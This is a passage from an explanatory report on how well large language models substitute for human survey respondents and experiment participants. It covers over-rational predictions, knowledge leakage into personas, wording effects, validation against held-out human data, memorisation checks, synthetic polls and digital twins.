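Removing the step-by-step reasoning made the predictions less rational but no better overall. The best correlation with human choices fell from 0.64 to 0.60, and GPT-4-Turbo appeared to ignore the probabilities in some problems. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to human choices when it had to predict what monkeys would do.

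Averaging a model's answers helps only when they vary from one run to the next. Without reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo answered each problem at least 15 times and reached that correlation of 0.60, while GPT-4o answered once and reached 0.48. Liu, Geng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to sampling noise. With reasoning, repeated answers to a random sample of 1,000 choices were identical, so there was no noise to remove.

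A reader may not notice that the predicted choices are too rational. In a second task, the models and human participants inferred what someone wanted from what that person chose. GPT-4o's inferences correlated 0.97 with the participants', because people also expect others to act rationally. A designer who judges simulated choices by whether they look plausible is therefore likely to approve ones that are too rational.

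*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) comes nearest to repeating the test on newer models, although it examined 20 models' own choices, not their predictions about people. The choices of frontier reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 correlated between 0.86 and 1 with expected value. For 360 people, the correlation was 0.14, probably because the study used gambles on which people tend not to choose by expected value. No frontier model's choices correlated more than 0.42 with people's. Ge and colleagues compared related open models and traced the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that thinking models behave more rationally.

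Ge and colleagues found that replacing the stated odds with a list of past outcomes made every frontier model behave more like people, although the reasoning models changed only moderately.

Overestimating how logical people are matters more when a model competes against them. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes models playing the Keynesian beauty contest, in which players win by anticipating what the others will guess. The models often lost because they expected their human opponents to reason more logically than those opponents did.

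### Characters who know too much

A simulated participant can draw on everything the model learned in training, including facts the character has never come across. Lee and colleagues tested whether a prompt can keep such facts out of the answers. They paired each obscure but real item with an invented one that had a similar name, such as the food supplement psyllium husk with "Psyllyer humb". Simulated participants with little knowledge of the field then rated both items in each pair on a seven-point scale. The models were five versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5, released in 2026.

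When the prompt said that the simulated participant had never heard of the real item, the participant consistently denied knowing it, across 96 questions to each of two models. But under the same prompt, real items with a good record still scored 0.32 points higher than their twins on average (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41), and all five models showed the gap. Asking a simulated participant what it knows is therefore not an adequate check.

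For items with a bad record, whether the real item scored higher or lower than its twin depended on the question. On questions about a hazard for which there was evidence, the real item scored 0.36 points lower, as if the participant knew of the danger. On questions about a company or organisation, the real one scored 0.44 points higher despite its record, perhaps because its name was familiar. Across all the bad items the average gap was only 0.08, so a designer who checked only that average would have missed both errors.

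Lee and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison. People who have never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer its name to the invented one, so the exact size of the leak is uncertain. But the method needs only text replies, so a designer can use it before recruiting anyone. It would be useful wherever the right answer is public knowledge, as it often is in medicine, where simulated patients tend to do better than real ones.

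### Small changes of wording

Wording affects people too, so a model that reacts to it isn't necessarily wrong. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked whether models react in the way people do. Their starting point is a theory in which a shopper values a product of quality q and price p at

u = α_Q q − α_P p

where the two weights α depend on the context. In a farm shop, jam seems like a treat, so quality counts for more. In a convenience store, it seems like a staple, and price counts for more.

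Sun and colleagues had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of each of 100 products, in about 140,000 trials. Before each choice, a sentence or two presented the purchase as a treat or as routine. Every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase was presented as a treat, on average more than twice as often. People's choices shift in the same direction.

Sun and colleagues then varied the prices and qualities to estimate how much weight ten of the models gave to each. According to the theory and earlier human studies, a treat should make shoppers less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and wording showed both changes, and 12% showed the reverse of both. A simulation might therefore match how often real shoppers buy the fancy jam but wrongly predict how many would keep buying it after a price rise. The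 study recruited no new human shoppers, so this conclusion depends on the theory being right about people.

Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect of wording, and averaging across models corrected the weights for only one of the five kinds of wording. In the gambling study by Ge and colleagues, by contrast, reasoning models were almost unaffected by the order of the options or by whether they were described as gains or losses. Conversational models were far more sensitive to both than people were. For choices of that kind, switching to a reasoning model makes a simulated participant's answers more stable, but also too rational.

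Some wording effects average out. If a model tends to choose whichever option comes first, presenting both orders equally often cancels that tendency. Quirks of phrasing can partly cancel across many paraphrases, such as the ten that Albers and colleagues wrote for each of their prompts. But designers should average only over differences that would not matter to people. Averaging over the farm shop and the convenience store would remove the effect that a marketing study is meant to measure.

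### Do better models close the gap?

On the whole, more capable models have not matched human behaviour more closely. The broadest evidence is a May 2026 comparison by Binz and colleagues, which found that models fit human choices better before post-training than after it. The fit before post-training improved from one generation of the Qwen family to the next, so better training on text seems to help. Post-training then removed some of the benefit, with an average loss (Cohen's d) of 0.11 for training to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.07 for handling images. These effects are small but have been growing, as the Qwen family shows.

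Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation for why post-training makes models worse at predicting human choices. If post-training only made models put nearly all the probability on one choice when people are divided, their most probable choice should still match the human one at least as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often. A designer therefore can't expect to fix the problem just by making the model's output more random.

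The customer-service comparison, from March 2026, supports the same conclusion. The best of the 31 simulated customers, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while people scored 92.7 when compared with other people. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5.1 (74.7 and 73.5). Zhou and colleagues plotted the index against the models' ratings on a public chatbot leaderboard, and found that a higher rating reliably went with a more realistic customer only in the GPT series.

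A third study from March 2026, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), examined what people choose to work on when nobody tells them. It used a game with six potions, each with its own hidden recipe. In each round the player picks a potion and then guesses its ingredients. The 175 human players spread their choices widely. The entropy of those choices, a measure of how evenly they tried the potions, averaged 1.67, where a perfectly even spread gives 1.79. Players often worked through possible recipes in order, and later cycled through the potions they had solved.

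Five models from 2025 or earlier played 50 games each. GPT-5 and Qwen3 mostly found an easy recipe and repeated it, so they succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on a surprise test of all the recipes. Runs of the same model also resembled one another much more than people did. Step-by-step reasoning raised the scores above human levels but did little to make the models' choices of potion more like people's. Telling the models they were student participants also changed little.

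Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. It matched people in how often it chose easy potions and how often it repeated one, although its choices were still less evenly spread than theirs. Molinaro and colleagues think that more sophisticated training might lead models to choose goals as people do. They later tested the newer GPT-5.4 on the same on-screen game that people had played, and their conclusions did not change.

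Some results do favour newer models. Ge and colleagues found that larger models were generally closer to people than smaller ones of the same type. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models a large set of economic experiments designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like people, but in tasks about beliefs they often gave the rational answer instead. A newer model may therefore help a designer learn what people prefer, but may be worse at reproducing their misjudgements.

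Training on behaviour has helped more than general ability has. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model trained on recorded choices from psychology experiments, on tasks outside its training data. It fitted people's behaviour better than the same model did before that training, by a Cohen's d of 0.28. Post-training typically worsens the fit by about half as much.

That success has not carried over to every kind of behaviour. Centaur was one of the five models in the potion game, where it matched people poorly. Zhou and colleagues included four models trained to imitate users or to seem human, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the best general models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the models' difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions. At least three of the four are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show what the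 same training would do for a large model.

One of the four, UserLM, was trained on real chatbot conversations, and it did better when Liu, Yun and colleagues tested it on conversations of that kind. It wrote 90 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users, which was much closer than any of the models with persona prompts. It also made grammatical errors about as often as people do. But its vocabulary was far narrower than that of real users, and some of the test conversations came from the collection it had trained on, which gave it an advantage. Training on behaviour seems to work best in situations similar to those the data came from, so a designer who wants to use it for a new situation will need at least some human records from a similar one.

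## How to test a substitute against human data

Designers also need human records to test whether a substitute is good enough for a particular decision. They can easily use up these records before the test, for example by adjusting the prompt to fit all of them. The following procedure avoids this, with the smoking app as the example.

1. Write down the decision, the population and the behaviour. The app's designer must decide which of five options to use in each of eight user states. The population is smokers who install the app, and the behaviour is the effort they make, not the effort they say they would make.
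2. Set a pass mark before seeing any results, and derive it from the decision. A poor message does little harm, so the designer might accept predictions of effort that are off by one point out of ten, provided that the finished policy gets more effort from users than options picked at random.
3. Collect human data that the model cannot have read, or reserve some that already exist. Split them into a calibration set and a confirmation set, with no person in both.
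4. Run several prompt wordings and several models on the calibration set, and keep the combination that does best.
5. Run that combination once on the confirmation set, compare the result with the pass mark, and report every combination tried.
6. Run a downstream test: build the policy from the substitute and try it on people.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, showed how much the choices in step 4 can affect the result. In a sample of 85 people, belief in a just world correlated 0.26 with a preference between Black and white Americans. Cummins simulated the same people in 252 ways, varying the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt and the way it presented the questions. The simulated correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The best combination gave 0.24, but raising its randomness setting from 1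 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18. A researcher who chooses a combination after seeing the results could therefore report anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one.

Calibration helps only with enough people. When Cummins split the 85 people in half, the combination that fitted best in one half gave a correlation of 0.169, compared with 0.165 in the human data. In the other half, the same combination gave −0.02, compared with 0.357 in the human data. With 500 people from a political survey, the chosen combination matched the second half much better. Its simulated pattern of associations between answers correlated 0.88 with the human pattern in the calibration half and 0.80 in the confirmation half.

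Software can make it easier to run many combinations of models and personas. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, turn a published study into a program that keeps the procedure fixed while researchers change the model or the personas. They don't regard the output as a replacement for human evidence.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it compares | What a good score can hide |
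|---|---|---|
| Average error | The substitute's mean answer and the human mean | Errors that cancel, such as too much effort predicted for one group and too little for another |
| Distance between distributions | The whole spread of answers | Answers attached to the wrong people or situations |
| Direction and size of effects | The change that a treatment causes in each | Wrong starting levels, and wrong effects in subgroups |
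| Individual accuracy | Each person's answer and the prediction for that person | Errors that all lean the same way |
| Rate of rare events | How often an uncommon action occurs | Nearly everything, if the sample is small |
| Closed-loop behaviour | Whole sequences in which each action changes the next situation | Errors at different steps that offset each other in the final result |
| Observers' judgement | Whether people can tell the substitute from human records | Any error that matches what observers wrongly believe about people |

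A substitute that does well on one of these measures may do badly on another. In Cummins's sample of 85, the combinations that ranked people better by their belief in a just world tended to be worse at estimating how that belief related to the other scale. The designer therefore has to choose the measure closest to the decision.

A test should check the size of effects when the decision depends on it. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were systematically too large. A health agency may still be able to use such predictions to choose the best of ten leaflets, because the ranking can be right, but it can't use them to decide whether that leaflet is worth its printing costs.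 The test should also include treatments that do nothing, since Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison in which models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

Closed-loop tests matter for simulated drivers, players and others whose actions affect what happens next in the simulation. In an ordinary accuracy test, the model predicts the next action from situations recorded from people, so its mistakes never affect what it faces next. A simulated driver that brakes slightly late might score well at every recorded moment but still hit the car in front when its own braking determines the gap.

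Observers' judgement is the weakest evidence in the table because people readily accept simulated choices that are too rational. Even so, researchers often judge simulations of many interacting model-driven characters by how plausible they seem, according to a review by Larooij and Törnberg (2025), *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

The downstream test is needed because none of the measures shows whether the final decision is a good one. The cooking-game experiment by Carroll and colleagues was such a test, because it scored the soup delivered and not how well the human model predicted people's moves. A substitute with many errors can pass if they don't change the decision, while a few errors can lead to a bad decision even when overall accuracy is high.

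### What to compare a score with

Whether 70% accuracy is good depends on how easy the task is. In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) had 27 models predict how 1,511 people in Serbia would react to social media posts, and the models were right 70.7% of the time. But if 70% of people like a post, always guessing "like" would also give 70% accuracy.

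In a second study, Bojić and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between predicted and actual yes-or-no answers. Any guess that ignores the person and the post scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. The language models scored 0.29, which is better than such a guess, but a simple statistical model that used only word frequencies in the text scored 0.36.

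The comparison can come out differently for individuals and for groups. In *Simulating Public Opinion*, Miranda and Balbi (2025) predicted Americans' answers to ten political questions with small language models and with a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The two were about equally good at predicting individuals, but the language models came closer to the overall distribution of answers on most topics. The random forest was trained on two thirds of the respondents, while the language models were given none of the respondents' answers to the ten questions. A random forest is still worth trying first when a designer has enough human answers to train one.

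The alternative to a language model is often a meeting of experts. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared expert and model forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. The combined forecasts of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the real effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's. When no study is possible, matching the experts may be enough to justify using the model.

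When a study is possible, the designer should ask how many real people it would take to get an equally good answer. Cummins estimated a benchmark of this kind by repeatedly splitting the 85 people in half and comparing the halves. Cummins measured the distance between two sets of answers as the average amount by which answers must move to turn one distribution into the other, as a share of the scale. For belief in a just world, the two human halves were 0.05 apart and the simulated samples were on average 0.19 from the human data, so the simulations did clearly worse than another forty or so people would have.

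For the correlation between the two scales, however, the typical difference between human halves was 0.24, and the typical error of the simulations was 0.26. The closeness of these figures mainly shows that forty people are too few to measure a correlation, so it is weak evidence that the simulations are accurate. A small human sample is easy to match. In 99.7% of the splits, at least one of the simulated samples came closer to one human half than the other half did.

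The test-retest ceiling, the rate at which people repeat their own answers, is the upper limit for predicting individuals. In an invented example, people repeat 80% of their answers two weeks later and a digital twin predicts 68% correctly, so the twin scores 68/80, or 85% of the ceiling. The scores of 85% and 88% that Hullman and colleagues cite for digital twins are ratios of this kind. In the example, always giving the most common answer would score 75% if it were right 60% of the time, so anyone who reports such a ratio should give the ratio for this simple guess beside it.

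### When nothing goes wrong in the test

Some failures are too rare to show up in a normal test. Suppose that engineers tune an automated car on simulated motorists, then have it merge 110 times among real ones without a near miss. If each merge has the same chance p of a near miss and the merges are independent, the chance of n clean merges is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, solves

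(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 110 clean merges, the rate of near misses could still be as high as about 1 in 37. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the engineers need about 3,000 clean merges.

The engineers should plan for more than 3,000 merges. Even if the true rate were 1 in 2,000, half the maximum allowed, they would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 merges without a near miss. After one near miss, they would need about 4,700 merges in total to show the same thing.

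The calculation also assumes that the merges in the test resemble those in later use. If ten drivers made all 110 merges on one dry afternoon, the uncertainty is much greater than calculated. Simulated merges cannot replace missing human ones, because 3,000 merges among simulated motorists without a near miss put an upper limit only on the rate of near misses with simulated motorists.

It is hard to test whether a substitute reproduces rare human behaviour, because the human data may contain no examples of it. If one driver in 1,000 suddenly stops on the slip road, 500 recorded merges will more likely than not contain no example. A simulation in which nobody stops would then match the recordings in this respect.

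### Studies the model has already read

Step 3 of the procedure calls for data that the model cannot have read. A model may pass a test on a published study by remembering the results, and its success is then weak evidence of how it would do on an unpublished one. Researchers rarely check for this. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with people, and only one of those studies had tested models on new scenarios alongside human forecasters.

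One check is to change familiar test questions so that an answer the model remembers would be wrong. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, did this with 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. In one, a man cuts off a village elder's beard "to shame him", and they changed "shame" to "shave". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4, the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Across four models, including Centaur, the correlation with human ratings was between 0.97 and 0.99 for the original scenarios and between 0.46 and 0.64 for the altered ones.

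All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Careless reading, rather than memory of the ratings, could also explain the result. Either way, the near-perfect match on the original scenarios was a poor guide to how the models would rate the new ones.

Researchers can also check whether a model has memorised a study's result by asking for it. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a test in which researchers give a model a paper's reference and main claim, but no data, and ask for the effect size. If the answer is within 0.05 of the published Cohen's d, they flag the study as possibly contaminated. This is a useful screen, but a lucky guess will also trigger it, and a model that has memorised a result may still fail to report it.

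Testing a model on results published after its training data ended gives better protection against memorised answers. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that correlations remained high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain all of its success. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used a stricter test. Models forecast the results of economic studies from their registered plans, without web access, and Vivalt kept only papers whose results first appeared after the model's training cut-off. Vivalt then removed more papers after searching for earlier talks, abstracts and press reports. The models were also prompted to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the remaining papers but recalled some from the excluded ones, which suggests that the prompt can detect leaks.

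Such test sets go out of date quickly. Vivalt had 36 usable papers for models whose training ended before January 2026, but only 21 for GPT-6 Astra, whose training ended in April. A designer who moves to a newer model therefore has to check the papers' dates against that model's training cutoff, and may need new human data.

Memorisation is harder to spot when simulated people interact. Larooij and Törnberg point out that language models are trained on the social science literature, so a pattern that seems to emerge from the interaction may be copied from earlier studies. If simulated users split into hostile camps, for example, the model may be reproducing published descriptions of polarisation.

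### From tested studies to new ones

Even a clean test shows only how well a model matches people in the situations tested. Researchers often show that a model matches people in several studies and then use it in place of human participants in related ones, a practice known as "validate-then-simulate". In a February 2026 paper, Hullman and colleagues argue that success on the tested studies doesn't justify using the model alone in the others.

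Their argument builds on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues and has two parts. A test overstates how well the model will do in new situations if the tested situations were in its training data and the new ones were not. Even a model that predicts people accurately can give the wrong result, because its errors may be related to what the researcher is studying.

Take a study of how donations differ between supporters of two parties. The researcher fits

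Y = β₀ + β₁Z + η

where Y is the donation, Z is 0 for one party and 1 for the other, β₁ is the difference between them and η is everything else that affects donations. If the model's prediction differs from the real donation by an error ε, the estimate of β₁ is off by

Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

Suppose the parties are equally large, and the model predicts £1 too much for one and £1 too little for the other. Its average error is zero, but its estimate of the difference between them is off by £2. If the true difference is £2, the model's estimate will be either £4 or zero, depending on which party it overestimates. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which predicted labels were 90% accurate, yet the estimate based on them was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To rule out such bias in a new study, the researcher would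 need to know how the model's errors are distributed in that study, which normally requires the human data the model was supposed to replace.

The best reply to the objection that every new case needs its own proof is that science always generalises from tested cases. Doctors prescribe drugs to patients who were not in the trial, and psychologists draw conclusions about people in general from a few scenarios tested on a room of students. Human studies would also be of little use if they had to meet that standard.

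Vivalt's results support this reply. On 862 effects from the 21 most recent papers, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021 squared standard deviations, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The advantage remained after Vivalt removed the most accurately forecast papers, up to about half the sample, so it was not due to a few suspiciously good forecasts. Five of the six models also judged their own uncertainty well, as the ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%.

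But these models forecast effects directly rather than simulating participants, and the detailed plans that Vivalt selected may have made the studies easier to forecast. A method that works on one kind of study can also fail on another. Anthis, Liu and colleagues, who favour simulation, note in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) that the method behind GPT-4's strong results on survey experiments gave low correlations for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups.

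The reply therefore holds only under certain assumptions, most importantly that the new case comes from the same population as the tested ones. A researcher can ensure this by listing all the cases of interest and testing a random sample. Hullman and colleagues describe how Manning and Horton did this for economic games, by varying features such as the number of players and the money at stake. They used some of the sampled games to choose a prompt and others to measure its accuracy, which gave them a confidence interval for its accuracy across the whole list. The interval is valid even if the model has memorised some of the games, because a random sample should contain about the same share of memorised games as the full list.

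The model and prompt must also be the same in the test as in later use, and the test must include enough cases. An experiment with a thousand participants counts as one case.

Random sampling alone does not solve the donation problem, because it supports conclusions only about the quantity measured. If the decision depends on the difference between two groups, the test has to measure the error in that difference across many cases, as Vivalt did for treatment effects. The result is still an average, and a few papers with large errors accounted for much of the total error in Vivalt's sample. A designer who will make many similar low-stakes choices can rely on such an average, but someone making a single irreversible choice has less reason to, because their case may be one with a large error.

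These assumptions can be met for the smoking app. The designer can list the forty combinations of state and option, test a random sample of them on smokers, and use the model for the rest. A simulated commander in a war that has never been fought cannot be defended this way, because nobody can make a comparable list of future wars and test a random sample of them.

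## Results for survey respondents and experiment participants

*Out of One, Many*, a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, popularised the idea of replacing survey respondents with language models. The researchers gave GPT-3 descriptions of thousands of people who had answered the American National Election Studies between 2012 and 2020, and asked it to predict how each would vote. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a set of notes on such tests, the simulated votes correlated between 0.90 and 0.94 with the real ones, but the method failed for independents. The descriptions included party allegiance, which is nearly enough to predict a person's vote. Independents lack that cue, so they are a better test of the model's predictive ability.

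In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 adopt personas and rate how warmly they felt towards eleven social and political groups. The average ratings came close to those in the real survey. But researchers usually also want to know how warmth towards a group changes with traits such as age or income, which they estimate with regression coefficients. Of the coefficients estimated from the simulated answers, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. The simulated answers also varied less than the human ones, and the same prompt gave different results over three months.

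Both models are now outdated. Newer models show the same pattern of good averages and poor detail, though in some newer tests the averages are poor as well.

### Polls without people

Some companies now ask a model what the public thinks instead of asking the public, according to a question-and-answer page from the Pew Research Center. Pew, a non-profit that polls Americans, compared digital twins with high-quality opinion polls in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026). The twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew was not neutral, since it holds that measuring public opinion requires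 speaking to the public, but it has no rival product to sell.

Exaggerated differences between groups and near-universal answers can both result from a lack of variety among simulated people of the same kind. In an invented example, 65% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans favour a policy, and the two parties are equally large. A simulation that gives everyone their party's most common answer will report 100% support among Democrats and 0% among Republicans, widening the gap from 25 points to 100. Overall support would still be 50%, close to the true 52.5%, so someone who checked only the overall figure would miss the exaggerated gap.

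Models can also make the opposite error and understate the differences between groups. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes tests of a twin system called THESEUS, in which the model's estimates for every party group were too close to an even split. They were off by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 points for the whole sample. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when synthetic ones do badly. In the invented example, an even split in both parties would again give 50% overall, but with no gap between the parties.

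A simulation can get national opinion roughly right while exaggerating or understating the differences between parties. The way it records answers could be enough to determine which error it makes. A model that must give one answer per person may keep giving the most likely one, which would exaggerate the differences, while a model that reports probabilities may spread them too evenly across the answers, which would understate them. A pollster therefore can't apply a standard correction, such as halving every gap, without first finding out which error a system makes.

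THESEUS did much better on familiar questions than on new ones. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions it missed by as much as 12.8 points. Using newer models, combining models and adding live news did not help, and some of these changes made the answers worse. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as expected if nearly all of the error is bias.

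The newsletter article *AI polls are fake polls* quotes Ben Warner, a co-founder of the synthetic-audience company Electric Twin, who describes its task as using a large amount of data on perhaps 5,000 people to predict how they would answer another question. The article replies that a poll exists mainly to gather new data, so no prediction can replace it. This definition settles little, because a customer who only wants to know the answer may not care how it was produced. The errors on new questions are a more practical objection. If a model is accurate mainly where pollsters have already asked many people, it saves the least money where it is most accurate.

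A company might also try to reassure its customers by rerunning the simulation and getting the same answer. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested whether such consistency is a good reason to trust the answer, and *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises their results. They surveyed people about plant-based alternatives to meat in three weekly waves, with a new sample each time, and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The whole study has 11,648 observations on 123 survey variables.

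The simulated respondents came from three methods. The simplest used one prompt to generate a whole batch. An iterative method built respondents one after another. The most elaborate created a varied set of personas, then expanded it into a larger sample.

| Source of the answers | Average rate of passing the consistency checks between waves |
|---|---|
| Batch from a single prompt | 0.59 |
| Respondents built one after another | 0.75 |
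| Varied personas, then expansion | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

By this measure the elaborate method was as repeatable as fresh samples of people, but its average alignment with the human answers was a separate result: alignment stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and better generation methods improved it much less than they improved consistency. Consistency also varied by question. Demographic details and broad preferences were fairly stable from wave to wave, while product perceptions and relationships between variables, which are usually what market researchers pay for, were much less stable.

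Three weeks is also a short period. A simulation may give similar results from week to week and still change when the model's developer updates it, as the three-month shift in the earlier study by Bisbee and colleagues suggests.

### Predicting the results of experiments

A simulation doesn't have to be as accurate for an experiment as for a poll, because some errors cancel. Suppose simulated participants rate a policy half a point too favourably whether or not they have read a leaflet. A poll based on them will be off by half a point, but the error cancels out of the leaflet's estimated effect, which is the difference between readers' and non-readers' ratings.

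This may partly explain why Ashokkumar and colleagues got much better results than the pollsters, even with GPT-4, an older model. Their 70 experiments, all on nationally representative American samples, included 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They described a hypothetical American to GPT-4, showed it the text that one experimental group had read, and asked how that person would answer the survey question. They repeated this for many hypothetical people in each group and took the difference between the groups' average answers as the predicted effect.

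The predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects, across a slightly different set of 476 effects. The published version adds 15 megastudies, large experiments that try many treatments for the same purpose, with 606 effects in total. Correlations were lower for the megastudies, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A health agency choosing among forty reasonable and similar draft messages faces a problem closer to a megastudy, so it should expect a correlation nearer to those lower ones than to 0.85.

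The predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study for a general readership. Doubling every effect leaves a ranking unchanged, but it does serious damage to the planning of a study. The number of people needed in each of two groups, for the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the 5% level, is about

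15.7 / d²

If the real effect is 0.1, the researcher needs about 1,570 people per group. If a simulation predicts 0.2, the researcher will calculate that about 390 are enough. A study of that size has only a 29% chance of detecting the real effect, so the researcher may drop a treatment that works. Halving the simulated effect before calculating the sample size would help on average, but the factor of two comes from American survey experiments with GPT-4 and will be different for other models and subjects.

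### A hundred ideas, twenty of them true

Cui and colleagues tested a different use, simulating an experiment to see whether the result is statistically significant. They had models repeat 156 published psychology studies. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects that people had shown. But where the human study had found no significant effect, the models produced a significant one in up to 83% of cases.

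To see what these rates would mean in practice, imagine a researcher who has 100 ideas, of which 20 are true, and who simulates an experiment for each. At the highest rates that Cui and colleagues found, the results would look like this:

| | Significant in the simulation | Not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ideas | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| False ideas | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| All ideas | 82 | 18 | 100 |

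Of the 82 ideas that pass the simulation, 16 are true. That is about 20%, the same share as before the simulation, so the researcher has learned almost nothing. The ideas that fail are slightly more likely to be true (4 out of 18, or 22%). A human experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm would pass 16 true ideas and 4 false ones, so 80% of those that passed would be true.

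This calculation combines two maximum rates, which may come from different models. It also counts every idea with a published null result as false, though some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. But even if only half of the false ideas came out significant, 40 would pass along with the 16 true ones, and an idea that passed would still be more than twice as likely to be false as true.

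This is compatible with the strong correlations that Ashokkumar and colleagues found, because the size of a predicted effect can carry information about which treatments work better than others even when its statistical significance does not. Significance depends on the number of participants and on how much they differ, and simulated participants cost almost nothing and differ too little. If a change of wording shifts the simulated answers by a meaningless 0.05 standard deviations, 10,000 simulated participants per group will make the shift highly significant (z = 3.5). With enough simulated participants, nearly any treatment will appear to have a significant effect. A researcher with 100 ideas should therefore sort them by the size of the predicted effect and test as many from the top as the budget allows, plus a few chosen at random from the rest to find out what the ranking misses.

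Bickley notes that accuracy was also somewhat higher for white and Republican samples. In Pew's polls, however, accuracy was among the lowest for Republicans. Both can be true because a model can misjudge what Republicans think of a policy and still predict fairly well how much a message will sway them. Checking one kind of output is therefore little help in identifying the groups for which another kind will be inaccurate.

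### Twins that resemble everyone

A digital twin should avoid some of these problems, because it draws on what one real person has said at length. In 2024, Park and colleagues used GPT-4o to build twins of 1,052 people from interview transcripts. The twins predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers, although the interviews brought no advantage in economic games. Toubia and colleagues then released Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 people who each answered over 500 questions. Their twins had an average accuracy of 72% on questions held back for testing, or 88% of the test-retest ceiling. Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer came to the person's own, not how often the two were the same. The same twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects tested.

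Both teams mostly used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have appeared in the models' training data. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 preregistered studies, some of which were replications and others unpublished or new. The studies compared people from the Twin-2K-500 panel with their digital twins on topics from privacy and fairness to luxury goods and job applications. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, and the prompt for each contained about 128,000 characters of that person's earlier answers.

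Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated with those of their human counterparts at only 0.197 on average. Squaring this gives about 0.04, so on a typical question the twins' answers accounted for roughly 4% of the differences between people. But the same answers had an accuracy of 0.748, which sounds respectable. The explanation lies in how Peng and colleagues, like others before them, calculate accuracy:

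accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the person's answer and the twin's) / (range of the scale)

Even bad guesses score fairly high, because on a scale from 1 to 7 they are rarely off by the full six points. Random answers scored 0.629. An earlier study asked the same panel a different set of questions twice, and people's second answers scored 0.817 against their first. This figure is used as the ceiling, and dividing each score by 0.817 expresses it as a share of that ceiling.

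| Source of the answer | Accuracy | Share of the ceiling |
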